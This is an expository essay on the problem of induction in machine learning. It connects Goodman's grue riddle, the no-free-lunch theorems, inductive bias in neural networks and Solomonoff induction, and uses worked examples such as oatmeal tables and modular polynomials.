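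Some purely qualitative predicates, however, are useless for prediction. Suppose that no two emeralds have exactly the same mass, and consider the predicate "has one of the masses m₁, …, mₙ, or is blue", where the list gives the mass of every emerald in the sample. Every sampled emerald satisfies it, and it mentions no time or place. No other emerald has a mass on the list, so if we project the predicate, we should expect all the others to be blue. Similarly, a photo classifier could memorise the pixels and label of every training photo and label everything else "dog".

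Lewis could say that such a patchwork is not a natural property. We would then need a way to recognise natural properties before we know which predictions succeed. Scorzato doubts that anyone can explain why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except by pointing out that it appears in our best theories. But then we can't use naturalness to decide which theories to prefer. He adds that a theory stated in natural predicates can still be bad, for example if it consists of a crude general law and a long list of exceptions.

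Natural categories do have one measurable advantage. Thorn and Schurz simulated domains of a million objects that clustered around eight prototypes in a space of four qualities. They drew random samples and divided the objects into eight categories, either by cutting one quality into equal slices or by fitting clusters to the sample. With small samples, a cluster's share of the sample predicted its share of the whole domain slightly better than a slice's did. The advantage faded as the samples grew. It also depends on the objects being clustered, as they were by design in this simulation.

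### Random samples and intrinsic properties

In their main answer to the riddle, which doesn't require natural properties, Thorn and Schurz argue that projecting "green" is reliable under ideal conditions for induction, while projecting "grue" is not. The sampling must be random, so that every possible sample of a given size is equally likely. There must also be "domain stability", which means roughly that choosing a different sample would not change what the objects are like.

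Let G be the set of green things. Let G* be the set of things that are either green and in the sample, or not green and not in the sample. Suppose that all 10,000 objects in a domain are green and that we draw 100 of them. All 100 are in G, and so is everything else, so projecting G gives the right answer, 100%. All 100 are also in G*, but nothing outside the sample is. Projecting G* therefore gives an estimate of 100%, when only 1% of the domain is in G*.

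A simulation covered a million random cases for each possible frequency of G. The average error in projecting G was always below four percentage points, and it was largest when half the objects were G. Projecting G* worked only when about half the objects were G.

Thorn and Schurz acknowledge that their simulations alone can't settle the matter. They fixed which objects were G before drawing the sample, and if they had fixed which were G* instead, G would have been the unreliable one. They justify their choice by saying that green is an *intrinsic* property, one that depends on the stone itself. If somebody had picked a green stone from outside the sample, it would still have been green, but it would have become G*.

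A speaker of the grue language might claim that grue is the intrinsic property. Thorn and Schurz answer that whether a property is intrinsic does not depend on who is speaking, so one side is mistaken, and that common sense and science support green. This is a better reason for preferring green than the habits of a language. It relies on science, which is itself inductive, but they are not trying to answer a sceptic about all induction.

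The argument's conditions are a more serious limitation. The authors concede that actual sampling probably never satisfies domain stability exactly. Random sampling is the harder requirement to meet when learning from examples, because each later case must have had the same chance of being in the sample as the cases we saw. Photos with yellow corners had no chance of being in the sample. The argument explains why grue-like predicates fail when old and new cases have a common source, but it doesn't cover a distribution shift.

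Even when the observed and unobserved cases have a common source, that doesn't settle which regularities may be projected. Thorn and Schurz discuss Eric Johannesson's example of a device that computes an unknown function from whole numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 to 0 or 1. We observe the outputs for 1,000 random inputs, and all of them fit some function f. Another function f* agrees with f on those 1,000 inputs and disagrees on all the others. On their account, neither "agrees with f" nor "agrees with f*" is projectible unless we know something about which functions the device is likely to compute, even if the observed outputs are 1 for every even number and 0 for every odd one. This is supervised learning with yes-or-no labels, the setting of the no-free-lunch theorems, and a learner's preference for f still has to come from something other than the observed data.

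### Leaving it to science

Hatef defends the view that natural science will eventually identify the projectible predicates. One objection is that science is inductive, so it needs projectible predicates before it can discover any. Hatef considers the suggestion that some scientific inferences avoid this circularity. For example, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using a fairly small number of oil drops and drew a conclusion about all electrons. But Hatef recognizes that this inference works only if electrons form a uniform kind, which is the sort of knowledge in question.

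Hatef replies that our confidence in scientific kinds comes from philosophical arguments for realism, not from scientific method. One such argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. He admits that his reply becomes circular again if such arguments depend on induction. This one probably does, since it begins from the past success of science and most people also use it to justify trust in future predictions.

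He has better evidence that science improves the categories it starts with. Colour was important in early classifications of the elements, but the periodic table uses atomic number. Beginners judge the similarity of fish by their form, while experts also consider their ecology. A researcher can begin with imperfect predicates and replace them with better ones, even without a proof that the first ones were sound. This advice is less useful to a bank that wants to know which words in a loan application matter than it is to a chemist, because there is no comparable science of loan applications.

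### Simplicity tied to measurement

Scorzato tries to defend simplicity by limiting how we may redescribe a theory. He begins with an extreme version of Goodman's symmetry. For any theory, however complicated, we can invent a symbol Ξ that combines all its assumptions and write the theory as Ξ = 0. Every theory then has just one assumption, so counting assumptions is pointless.

But somebody has to measure the quantities in a theory. Scorzato requires a single direct measurement to give a central value with a connected (more precisely, convex) range of error around it. For example, a single thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 °C".

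Suppose we look at a green emerald very close to T and are slightly unsure of the time. On a chart of colour against time, this observation is a single small box. Translating it into "grue" and "bleen" splits the box in two, because the stone is grue if the time is before T and bleen if it is after. We could measure grue directly by drawing one large box around both parts, but that would make the theory less accurate. Long after T, we also can't tell whether a green emerald is grue unless somebody recorded when it was first examined.

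Scorzato defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its shortest formulation, in any language, that preserves its logical content and what we can measure with the same precision. The theory must include the directly measurable quantities it needs, so a theory that uses "grue" needs an extra definition. He rejects a theory if another is at least as simple and as accurate, and is clearly simpler or more accurate.

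He applies this to a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could define "Ξ-people" as everyone except those alleged residents and state a neat law that Ξ-people rarely lie. But researchers in every field could use that word without losing accuracy only if surveys on every subject asked whether the respondent had ever lived in Bielefeld.

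This asymmetry is real, and it improves on simply counting words. Its weak point is the notion of direct measurement, because Scorzato concedes that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional. Thorn and Schurz imagine an agent called Tamara whose sensor combines time and colour and always correctly reports whether things are grue. To exclude her reading from the basic measurements, we would have to look inside the sensor and decide that colour and time are more basic than grue. No one can search every possible formulation of a theory, either, so Scorzato says that scientists estimate a theory's complexity from its existing formulation in ordinary scientific language. That brings back some of the dependence on established vocabulary that he criticised in Goodman.

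### What the input encoding settles

Before a learning program is trained, someone decides what to record about each case and how to record it, so part of Goodman's question already has an answer.

Suppose a hospital database has a column, g, in which 1 means a positive test and 0 a negative one, until a software update at time T swaps the codes. Let e be the patient's true result. The doctors always treat patients who test positive, so their rule depends only on e, but in the database it depends on both g and the date. A learner biased toward sparse hypotheses and trained on records from before T will use g alone, and after the update it will recommend treatment for patients who tested negative. If the database has no dates, the hypothesis class doesn't contain the correct rule.

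If the column had recorded e, omitting the date would be harmless, even helpful, because no hypothesis could then switch at T. People usually do record something closer to e than to g. Scorzato attributes this to the influence of past successful theories on which features we record. Entrenchment can therefore affect a program that has no information about the history of language.

Text raises the same issue. A language model receives *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number from a fixed list. If every whole word has its own number, the numbers for "happy" and "unhappy" are as unrelated as those for any other two words, and a rule about the prefix "un-" has to list the many words that contain it. If "un" and "happy" are separate tokens, the rule can refer to the single token "un".

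The usual encoding of photos as pixels can favour the wrong rule. "The top-left pixel is red" depends on one pixel, while "this is a cat" depends on a great many. If the corner's colour happens to match the animal throughout the training set, the rule that uses the fewest pixels is the shortcut of checking that colour. But a rule's simplicity for a network need not depend on how few pixels it uses. Aaronson and colleagues note that the first layer often mixes the inputs by an arbitrary linear transformation, after which a rule that used one input may depend on many. Which rule is simplest for a network therefore depends on its design and training as well as on the pixels.

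## The no-free-lunch theorems

In Johannesson's example, 1,000 observed outputs gave no reason to prefer the rule f to its rival f*. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result from one pair of rules to all possible rules. David Wolpert derived an early version in 1992 and the best-known one in 1996, and Cullen Schaffer published his in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance". These results concern an average, which people often leave out when they summarise the theorems as showing that no learning algorithm is better than any other, or than guessing. Most of the dispute about the theorems is over whether that average means anything.

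### The theorem

Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and every label is yes or no. A learner is any procedure that turns training cases into a hypothesis. A learner's *off-training-set error* is its hypothesis's error rate on inputs that did not occur in the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) state the basic result in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. For every learner and every set of training inputs that leaves some inputs out, the off-training-set error is exactly 1/2 when averaged uniformly over all target functions.

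"Uniformly" means every possible target function counts equally. The training inputs can come from any distribution. If the labels are noisy, Wolpert and Schaffer average over every possible probability of a "yes" at each input, and the result is still 1/2.

The theorem requires every wrong answer to be penalized equally, and it can fail under other scoring rules. If the labels are 0, 1 and 2 and the penalty is the squared difference between answer and label, always answering 1 gives an average penalty of 2/3, while always answering 0 gives 5/3. A companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), covers such differences. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a separate theorem, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, about algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem rather than learn from labelled cases.

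### The proof by counting

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the central step by counting. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct outputs for m of the inputs. A function consistent with these observations can have any output at each of the other n − m inputs, so there are k^(n−m) such functions. Fixing the output at one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of these functions give that output there. This is 1/k of them, whichever unseen input and output we fix.

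A learner's prediction for an unseen input is therefore right for 1/k of the remaining functions. The learner can't adjust its prediction to the target, because all these functions produce the same training data. The same holds for every unseen input and every possible set of training labels, so the average accuracy on unseen inputs over all targets is also 1/k, or 1/2 for yes-or-no labels. A larger training set leaves fewer unseen inputs but doesn't improve the average accuracy on them.

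Feedback after each prediction doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the results from earlier days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history.

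### Eight bowls of oatmeal

In another version of the breakfast example, each bowl of oatmeal has three yes-or-no features, for its temperature, colour and smell, so there are eight possible bowls. Suppose we have tasted five of them.

| Bowl | Hot? | Bright? | Smelly? | Tasty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
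| 5 | no | yes | no | no |
| A | yes | yes | no | ? |
| B | no | yes | yes | ? |
| C | yes | yes | yes | ? |

Of the five bowls tasted so far, the hot ones are tasty and the cold ones are not. A pattern learner extends this to the other three bowls and predicts that A and C are tasty and B is not. An opposite learner predicts the reverse for each. Eight target functions agree with the five tasted bowls, one for each way of labelling A, B and C.

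| Target | A | B | C | Pattern learner: number right | Opposite learner: number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both learners average 1.5 out of 3. So would a learner that always said yes, or one that tossed a coin.

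The tasted bowls look like good evidence that temperature matters and the other features don't. Bowls 1 and 2 differ only in temperature, as do bowls 3 and 4, and in each pair only the hot bowl is tasty. In two other pairs only the smell differs, in a third only the colour differs, and none of these differences affects whether a bowl is tasty.

But to see whether temperature also matters for bright, smelly bowls, we have to compare B with C. Their labels differ in four of the eight targets (2, 3, 6 and 7), and in two of those four, the cold bowl is the tasty one. Their labels would also differ in half of the possible targets if we had tasted nothing. Similarly, bowls 2 and A differ only in colour, and their labels differ in four of the eight targets.

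Bowls 1 and 2 have different labels, so the data prove that temperature is relevant somewhere. Under the uniform average, however, no pattern in the data is evidence that a feature is relevant or irrelevant to unseen cases, because half the remaining targets give different labels to any two inputs of which at least one is unseen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, in which half of all rules separate any two cases, a precursor of this result.

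### Choosing the worst learner

Practitioners often use *cross-validation* to choose between learning algorithms. They split the training data into parts, train each candidate on all but one part, and test it on the part left out. They repeat this for each part and keep the candidate with the lowest error. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the candidate with the highest error. Both procedures turn training data into a hypothesis, so both are learning algorithms and have an average off-training-set error of 1/2.

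*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) works through a case with two candidate learners. The majority learner gives every unseen input the label that was more common in training, and the anti-majority learner gives it the less common label. If the target gives all inputs the same label, cross-validation chooses the majority learner and is right about every unseen input, while anti-cross-validation chooses the anti-majority learner and is wrong about all of them.

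The theorem implies that anti-cross-validation must do better on some other targets. One such target labels every bowl in the training set "tasty" and every other bowl "not tasty". The majority learner again predicts all the held-out labels correctly, so cross-validation chooses it and is then wrong about every unseen bowl. Anti-cross-validation chooses the anti-majority learner and is right about all of them. Both targets produce the same training data, and the uniform average gives them equal weight.

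### Is the uniform average neutral?

Choosing a target uniformly from all functions favours no rule, but it is the same as tossing a fair coin for each input's label, so the labels already seen carry no information about the others. All learners do equally well on average because there is nothing to learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Rao and colleagues, who in 1995 called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". The point goes back at least to George Boole, who observed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, earlier draws are no guide to later ones.

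An example shows how strong this assumption is. Suppose a learner correctly predicts 20 held-out labels. If the labels were coin tosses, the chance of this would be about one in a million. Someone who was 99.9% sure beforehand that the labels were coin tosses, and who gave the other 0.1% to the learner's pattern holding everywhere, should now be about 99.9% sure of the pattern. To still expect the next prediction to be fifty-fifty, she would have had to give the pattern practically no chance from the start. Hicks (1995) made a related point in a mailing-list discussion of the theorem. If labels were coin tosses, cross-validation results would on average reveal the method's failure, because predictions and held-out labels would be uncorrelated.

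Her 0.1% also needs a defence. If she had given another 0.1% to the rule that the pattern holds for the observed cases and reverses for all others, the 20 successes would have supported both rules equally, and she would again expect the next prediction to be right about half the time.

Wolpert denies assuming that targets are really distributed uniformly. He describes the uniform average as a mathematical tool for comparing learners. He also argues that critics can't just say the real distribution is non-uniform, because the learners tie again if we average uniformly over all possible distributions of targets. Anyone who prefers one learner must therefore name a particular non-uniform distribution and defend it.

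Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same question arises about the average over distributions, and that Wolpert needs to justify giving the distributions equal weight. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to the learning problems the universe might produce.

Wolpert's defence works better for a weaker result that Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept. For every learner that uses only the training data, there is some target on which it does badly and another learner does well. The proof averages over all targets but doesn't assume that they are equally likely. Since the learner's errors average 1/2 over all targets, its error must be 1/2 or more on at least one target, and a learner that always returned that target would make no errors on it. This result only rules out a learner that succeeds whenever some learner can, and doesn't show that all learners are equally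 good.

### When test cases repeat

The theorem concerns only unseen inputs, but learning theorists usually measure error over all the cases a learner may meet, including repeats. If repeats are common, memorizing them reduces this error. Suppose 90% of a shop's orders come from regular customers, each of whom always makes the same yes-or-no choice. A program that remembers these choices and guesses the rest has an overall error of 5%, even if each customer's choice was originally a coin toss. A program that ignores the data has an error of 50%, so their errors are no longer equal.

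Wolpert regards off-training-set error as a way to separate generalising from memorising, rather than as the right or wrong measure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that when labels are noisy, there is still something to estimate even for inputs in the training set.

In much of machine learning, exact repeats are so rare that the two measures of error almost coincide. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report a bound by Roos and colleagues. With d yes-or-no features, m training cases and equally likely inputs, the two errors differ on average by at most m/2^d. For 40 features and a million cases, that is less than one in a million. The measures are often close for uneven distributions too. So repeats can't explain why learning theorists can prove that some methods work.

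### How learning theory can still favour some methods

The earlier sample-size guarantee for 30 yes-or-no features assumed the target was one of about 206 trillion rules, nearly all of them conjunctions. There are 2^(2^30) yes-or-no functions of 30 features, a number with over 300 million digits. The conjunctions are such a small fraction of these functions that they barely affect the average, so a learner can do very well on every conjunction and still have an average error of 1/2 over all functions.

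Another guarantee does not require the target to be in the hypothesis class H. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing the hypothesis in H with the fewest training errors. If training and test cases come from the same distribution, whatever it is, the expected error of ERM exceeds that of the best hypothesis in H by at most

√(ln |H| / (2m)).

For the same 206 trillion rules and 10,000 training cases, this is about four percentage points. "Anti-ERM" chooses the hypothesis with the most training errors. By the same reasoning, its expected error is within the same distance of the error of the worst hypothesis in H.

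These guarantees hold for every target, including random ones, yet they are consistent with the theorem's conclusion that ERM and anti-ERM do equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain why by comparing the best and worst hypotheses in H. If the labels of a billion inputs were coin tosses, all 206 trillion rules would typically have errors within about 0.02 percentage points of 50%. ERM would find nearly the best rule and anti-ERM nearly the worst, but the two rules would have almost the same error.

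More generally, once there are enough training cases to make the bound small, anti-ERM can beat ERM only if all the hypotheses in H are about equally good. If anti-ERM does better than guessing on a target and ERM does worse than guessing, no hypothesis in H predicts that target much better than chance.

### Learners that take a model as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's general answer depends on what a learning algorithm takes as input. The theorems apply to *data-only* algorithms, which need only training data to produce a hypothesis. Many standard algorithms are *model-dependent*, meaning that the user must also supply a model, such as a hypothesis class H. For example, the instruction to choose the hypothesis in H with the fewest errors has no meaning until someone specifies H.

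We can reasonably require such an algorithm to do well relative to the model we give it. ERM does, because with enough data it comes close to the best hypothesis in any class that is not too large, whereas anti-ERM comes close to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an "aberration" to say that the two are equally justified.

Cross-validation takes a list of candidate algorithms as its model. A simple version trains every candidate on the first half of m cases and compares them on the second half. With K candidates, the expected error of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln K / m). For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 cases, this is about 2.6 percentage points. The expected error of anti-cross-validation falls below that of the worst candidate by at most the same amount. There is good reason to prefer cross-validation if the candidates are the majority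 and anti-majority learners and every new case is drawn independently from the same source as the training data.

In Bayesian learning, the user supplies a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each candidate rule before the data arrive. If the prior expresses her beliefs, the Bayesian prediction is the best one according to those beliefs, and she can't consistently regard the opposite prediction as equally good. Many practitioners choose a prior partly for convenience. They can rely instead on theorems showing that, with a suitable prior, the predictions approach the best possible ones if the model contains the true distribution.

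This answer is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. ERM with a fixed class H is a data-only algorithm, so it fails on some targets, and ERM with a different class would succeed on some of these. The theorems therefore show that any choice of model is a bias, but not that ERM is no better than its opposite.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect their answer with a local view of induction. Elliott Sober accused Hume of confusing the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the stronger claim that every induction needs the same one, the uniformity of nature. If only the weaker claim is true, then before a hospital fits a model, it has to defend something like "a simple combination of these blood measurements predicts this disease well", rather than the uniformity of nature. Doctors can discuss and partly check the assumption about blood measurements.

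### What remains unjustified

The hospital still has to defend that assumption, and the guarantees for ERM do not help. We can take any class of rules for labelling cat and dog photos and replace each rule with one that gives the opposite answer when the corner pixel is not red. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that this kind of change leaves the VC-dimension the same, so bounds based on VC-dimension are equally good for both classes. These bounds are a reason to choose a class with a small VC-dimension, but not to choose one such class over another with the same VC-dimension.

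The answer also doesn't cover distribution shift. One objection to Sterkenburg and Grünwald is that ERM has a bias of its own, whatever class we give it, because it treats past success as a sign of future success. They accept this, but reply that this bias follows from the assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Trusting past success is provably right under that assumption, but the guarantee is lost without it, as in the red pixel example, where ERM could return either the plain rule or the reversing rule.

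The answer applies poorly to neural networks, although their success is what most needs explaining. A large network can represent almost any function, so we can learn little from its hypothesis class about which functions its users expect. Many settings of the weights fit the training data without error, and the training method reaches some of them rather than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that in deep learning the algorithm and its bias are not clearly separate.

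Sterkenburg and Grünwald also concede that a full justification would have to cover the choice of model, the assumption of a shared distribution and the translation of a practical question into inputs and labels. Support for these usually comes from earlier inductions, which need support themselves. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument also applies when a learner uses past problems to choose its bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the theorems do not deepen scepticism about induction, because justifying each assumption in turn soon leads outside machine learning to Hume's original problem.

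### Goodman's riddle or Hume's problem?

Several computer scientists, including Wolpert, have described the theorems as a formal version of Hume's argument. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they formalise Goodman's riddle instead. His main evidence is a proof of the theorem based on Schaffer's. For every target that a learner predicts well, the proof constructs another that agrees with it on all the training data and has the opposite label everywhere else. The second target is to the first as "grue" is to "green". The learner's loss on the second target cancels its gain on the first. Lauc also argues that the problem in both the theorems and the riddle is that the data support too many conclusions rather than none.

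Lauc is right about the construction, but Goodman also asked what makes "green" the right predicate to project. The theorem has the same symmetry that creates the riddle, because its uniform average treats green and grue targets alike, but it doesn't address Goodman's question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly take the riddle to be about which methods count as inductive, which the theorems don't need to answer because they cover every method.

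They compare the theorems with one half of Hume's argument, that logic can't prove that induction will work. The theorems show that for any learner there are logically possible targets on which it fails. Hume's sceptical conclusion also needs the other half, that experience can't justify induction either, and counting functions does not establish that.

The theorem also assumes that a single fixed rule labels both the old and the new cases, which Hume questioned. This assumption is weak, because a fixed rule can include the date among its features and switch labels at time T. For the same reason, some philosophers take Goodman's riddle to show that "nature is uniform" is an empty principle. The theorem is therefore closer to Goodman's riddle than to Hume's problem, but saying that it formalises the riddle would be too strong, because it leaves out Goodman's question.

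## Inductive bias and whether one bias can serve for everything

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the training data equally well. Tom Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) gives the standard argument that every learner needs one. Suppose a learner starts with every possible yes-or-no rule, keeps those consistent with its training cases, and classifies new cases by majority vote among them. The counting argument that proves the no-free-lunch theorem also shows that the vote on every unseen case is a tie, so the learner can only repeat its training data.

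### Restrictions and preferences

In the oatmeal example, where only the hot bowls among the five tasted were tasty, the learner can break the tie in two ways. Suppose it considers only conjunctions, such as "hot and not smelly", and the rule that always answers no. That leaves 28 of the 256 possible rules, and two of them fit: "hot" and "hot and not bright". Both imply that bowl B, which is cold, is not tasty, but they give different answers for A and C, which are hot and bright. If the learner also prefers shorter rules, it will choose "hot" and predict that A and C are tasty.

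Considering only conjunctions is a *restriction*, because it excludes some hypotheses. Favouring shorter rules is a *preference*, because it only ranks the hypotheses that remain. New data can overturn a preference, so if A turns out not to be tasty, the learner can switch to "hot and not bright". But if the true rule is "hot, or both bright and smelly", no conjunction is correct, and the learner can't fix the errors that more tasting reveals.

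Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a learner restricted to a small class of functions may fit even the training data badly. A learner with a preference ranks all possible functions, so it can always fit the training data, but it will do well on new cases only if its ranking suits the problem.

### How designers make differences irrelevant

In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg distinguishes a general learning rule from the more specific bias that a designer adds to it. His example is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. The general rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its training error. The specific bias lies largely in the network's architecture, which determines what the network can learn.

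LeCun's network was *convolutional*, meaning that it used filters, small grids of weights that compute the same weighted sum at every position in the image. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights, whereas a layer that connected each pixel of a 16 × 16 image to each of 256 outputs separately would need 65,536. A filter that detects a curved stroke in one place detects it everywhere. If later layers register only whether the stroke occurs, its position no longer affects the answer. Ignoring position is sensible for single digits, but not for a form on which a tick in the left box means "yes" and a tick in the right box means "no". Convolution doesn't make orientation irrelevant in the same way, which is useful because orientation distinguishes a 6 from a 9.

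*Weight decay* is a preference. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the training error, so a weight stays large only if it improves the fit enough. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose its two features are the animal and the corner pixel, with red coded as 0 and yellow as 1. If every training photo has a red corner, the pixel's weight doesn't affect the training error, so the penalty pushes that weight to zero. The pixel then doesn't affect the model's predictions when yellow corners appear.

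Weight decay is less helpful if the pixel's colour matches the animal in every training photo. The two features then always have the same value, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Among these, weight decay favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 1/2 and 1/2, so the model relies equally on the animal and the pixel.

The input encoding can also restrict the available hypotheses. The digit reader received greyscale images, so digits in inks of different colours but equal brightness produced identical inputs, and no hypothesis could give them different labels. That is harmless when reading zip codes, but a program meant to find corrections in red ink would need colour.

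### Two classes of 361 functions

Designers could avoid making such choices for each task if some general measure could identify the right class. The usual guarantees are better for smaller classes, but Ebtekar and colleagues show with a small example why size isn't enough to identify the right one.

In arithmetic modulo 19, numbers wrap around after 18, as hours do after 12. Suppose an unknown function f takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in that range. We have seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and we want to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0).

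Most people would guess the identity function, f₁(x) = x, which predicts 0. But the cubic

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits as well, because the product is zero at all three observed points. At x = 0 the product is −352, which equals 9 modulo 19, so f₂ predicts 9.

The class of all cubics, which includes the simpler polynomials, has 19⁴ = 130,321 members. Exactly 19 of them fit the data, one for each possible value of f(0), so this class gives no guidance. The linear functions a₁x + a₀ form a class with 19² = 361 members, and only the identity fits. But f₂ can be written as x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, so it belongs to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. This class also has 361 members, and only f₂ fits.

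The guarantees apply only to a class chosen before seeing the data, so it is partly justified to object that nobody would have thought of the second class in advance. If the three outputs had been random, a class of either kind would have had one chance in 19 of containing a function that fits, so a fit is mild evidence for a class chosen beforehand. But this is equally true of both classes, so it gives no reason to choose the linear one.

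A preference for low-degree polynomials would select the identity here, but it isn't a good general rule. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function that returns 0 for inputs from 0 to 9 and 10 for inputs from 10 to 18. Most people would call this function simple too, but a learner that prefers low degrees will predict it very badly.

### Learning a bias from past problems

In practice, people usually defend a bias by its past success. For example, linear rules have worked on many earlier problems, so we try them on the next one. But this is also induction, over whole problems instead of single cases, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch counting argument applies to it too.

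Suppose there are N problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k outputs, and that we have learned the first m functions completely. Each problem has kⁿ possible functions, so the remaining problems can turn out in k^((N−m)n) ways. Every possible function for the next problem occurs in the same number of these, k^((N−m−1)n). The proof numbers the functions and treats learning which function each problem has as an ordinary learning problem. If 1,000 breakfast problems have all turned out to depend on temperature alone, the next could still have any of the 256 possible rules, and each rule occurs in equally many of the remaining possibilities.

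Selection alone does not avoid the difficulty, although evolution has produced good learners from ancestors that knew almost nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues model evolution with an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures receive one number, and those whose function returns the same number survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three numbers correctly. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportion, only one survivor in 19 will handle a new number correctly, which is no better than chance.

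The initial bias can be very small, though. Suppose one creature in a million starts with the identity function and the rest have functions chosen uniformly at random. After six different inputs, about 98% of the survivors compute the identity. So evolution can greatly strengthen a bias but can't create one from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution started with a suitable bias, because simple arrangements of molecules, and therefore simple functions, occur more often than complicated ones. This plausibly explains why evolution works but, like Quine's appeal to natural selection, it relies on induction and so can't justify induction.

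### Solomonoff induction

If learning has to begin with some bias, perhaps we can choose one that rules out nothing a computer could predict. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method with such a bias for predicting the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Leonid Levin later made the method mathematically rigorous.

We fix a programming language in which programs are strings of bits, and consider every program that outputs a sequence. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), the probability of producing it by tossing a coin ℓ times. After each observed bit, we discard the programs that output a different bit. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight on programs that output 1 next.

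The real calculation involves infinitely many programs, but three are enough to show how it works.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
| alternate | 5 | 1/32 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| 1 three times, then 0 | 7 | 1/128 | 1, 1, 1, 0, … |

After a single 1, all three programs remain. The two that predict another 1 have 17/21 of the weight, so the probability of another 1 is about 81%. After three 1s, only "always 1" and "1 three times, then 0" remain, and the probability of a fourth 1 is 16/17, or about 94%. The program that switches to 0 resembles "grue". It fits every observation so far and has less weight only because it is longer.

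The main guarantee has a short proof, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives in a general form. Programs may also predict with probabilities, in which case we multiply a program's weight by the probability it gave to each observed bit. Let ν(x) be the probability that one program gives to the whole observed sequence x, let w be its initial weight, and let ξ(x) be the probability given by the mixture of all programs. The mixture is a sum that includes the term wν(x), so ξ(x) ≥ wν(x). If we measure a predictor's loss as minus the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to what happened, then

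loss of mixture − loss of program ≤ −log₂ w = ℓ.

The mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most ℓ bits, however long the sequence becomes. The difference between the two losses is called the *regret*. If some 100-bit program predicts the sequence perfectly, there are at most 100 steps at which the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less.

The bound holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary, so old and new cases don't have to come from one distribution. But it only compares the mixture with other predictors. If a pattern reverses at time T, a program that predicts the reversal has to include T, and the extra length increases the regret that the bound allows. In the small example, the mixture would have given a low probability to a 0 after three 1s.

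### Objections to a universal bias

In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued, against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, that no program can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg presents a short version of the argument. Suppose some program could learn every computable pattern. We could then build a sequence by running the program at each step to get its probabilities for 0 and 1, and choosing as the next bit one with probability at most 1/2. This procedure is itself computable, so the sequence has a computable pattern, but the program never learns to predict it.

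Solomonoff's method escapes Putnam's argument because no program can carry it out. A program that has produced no output may be about to produce some or run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. We can calculate better and better approximations to the mixture's predictions, but we can't know how close they are. Anyone who uses them must also decide when to stop calculating. Sterkenburg argues that if a program can make that decision, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, we can't really carry out the method.

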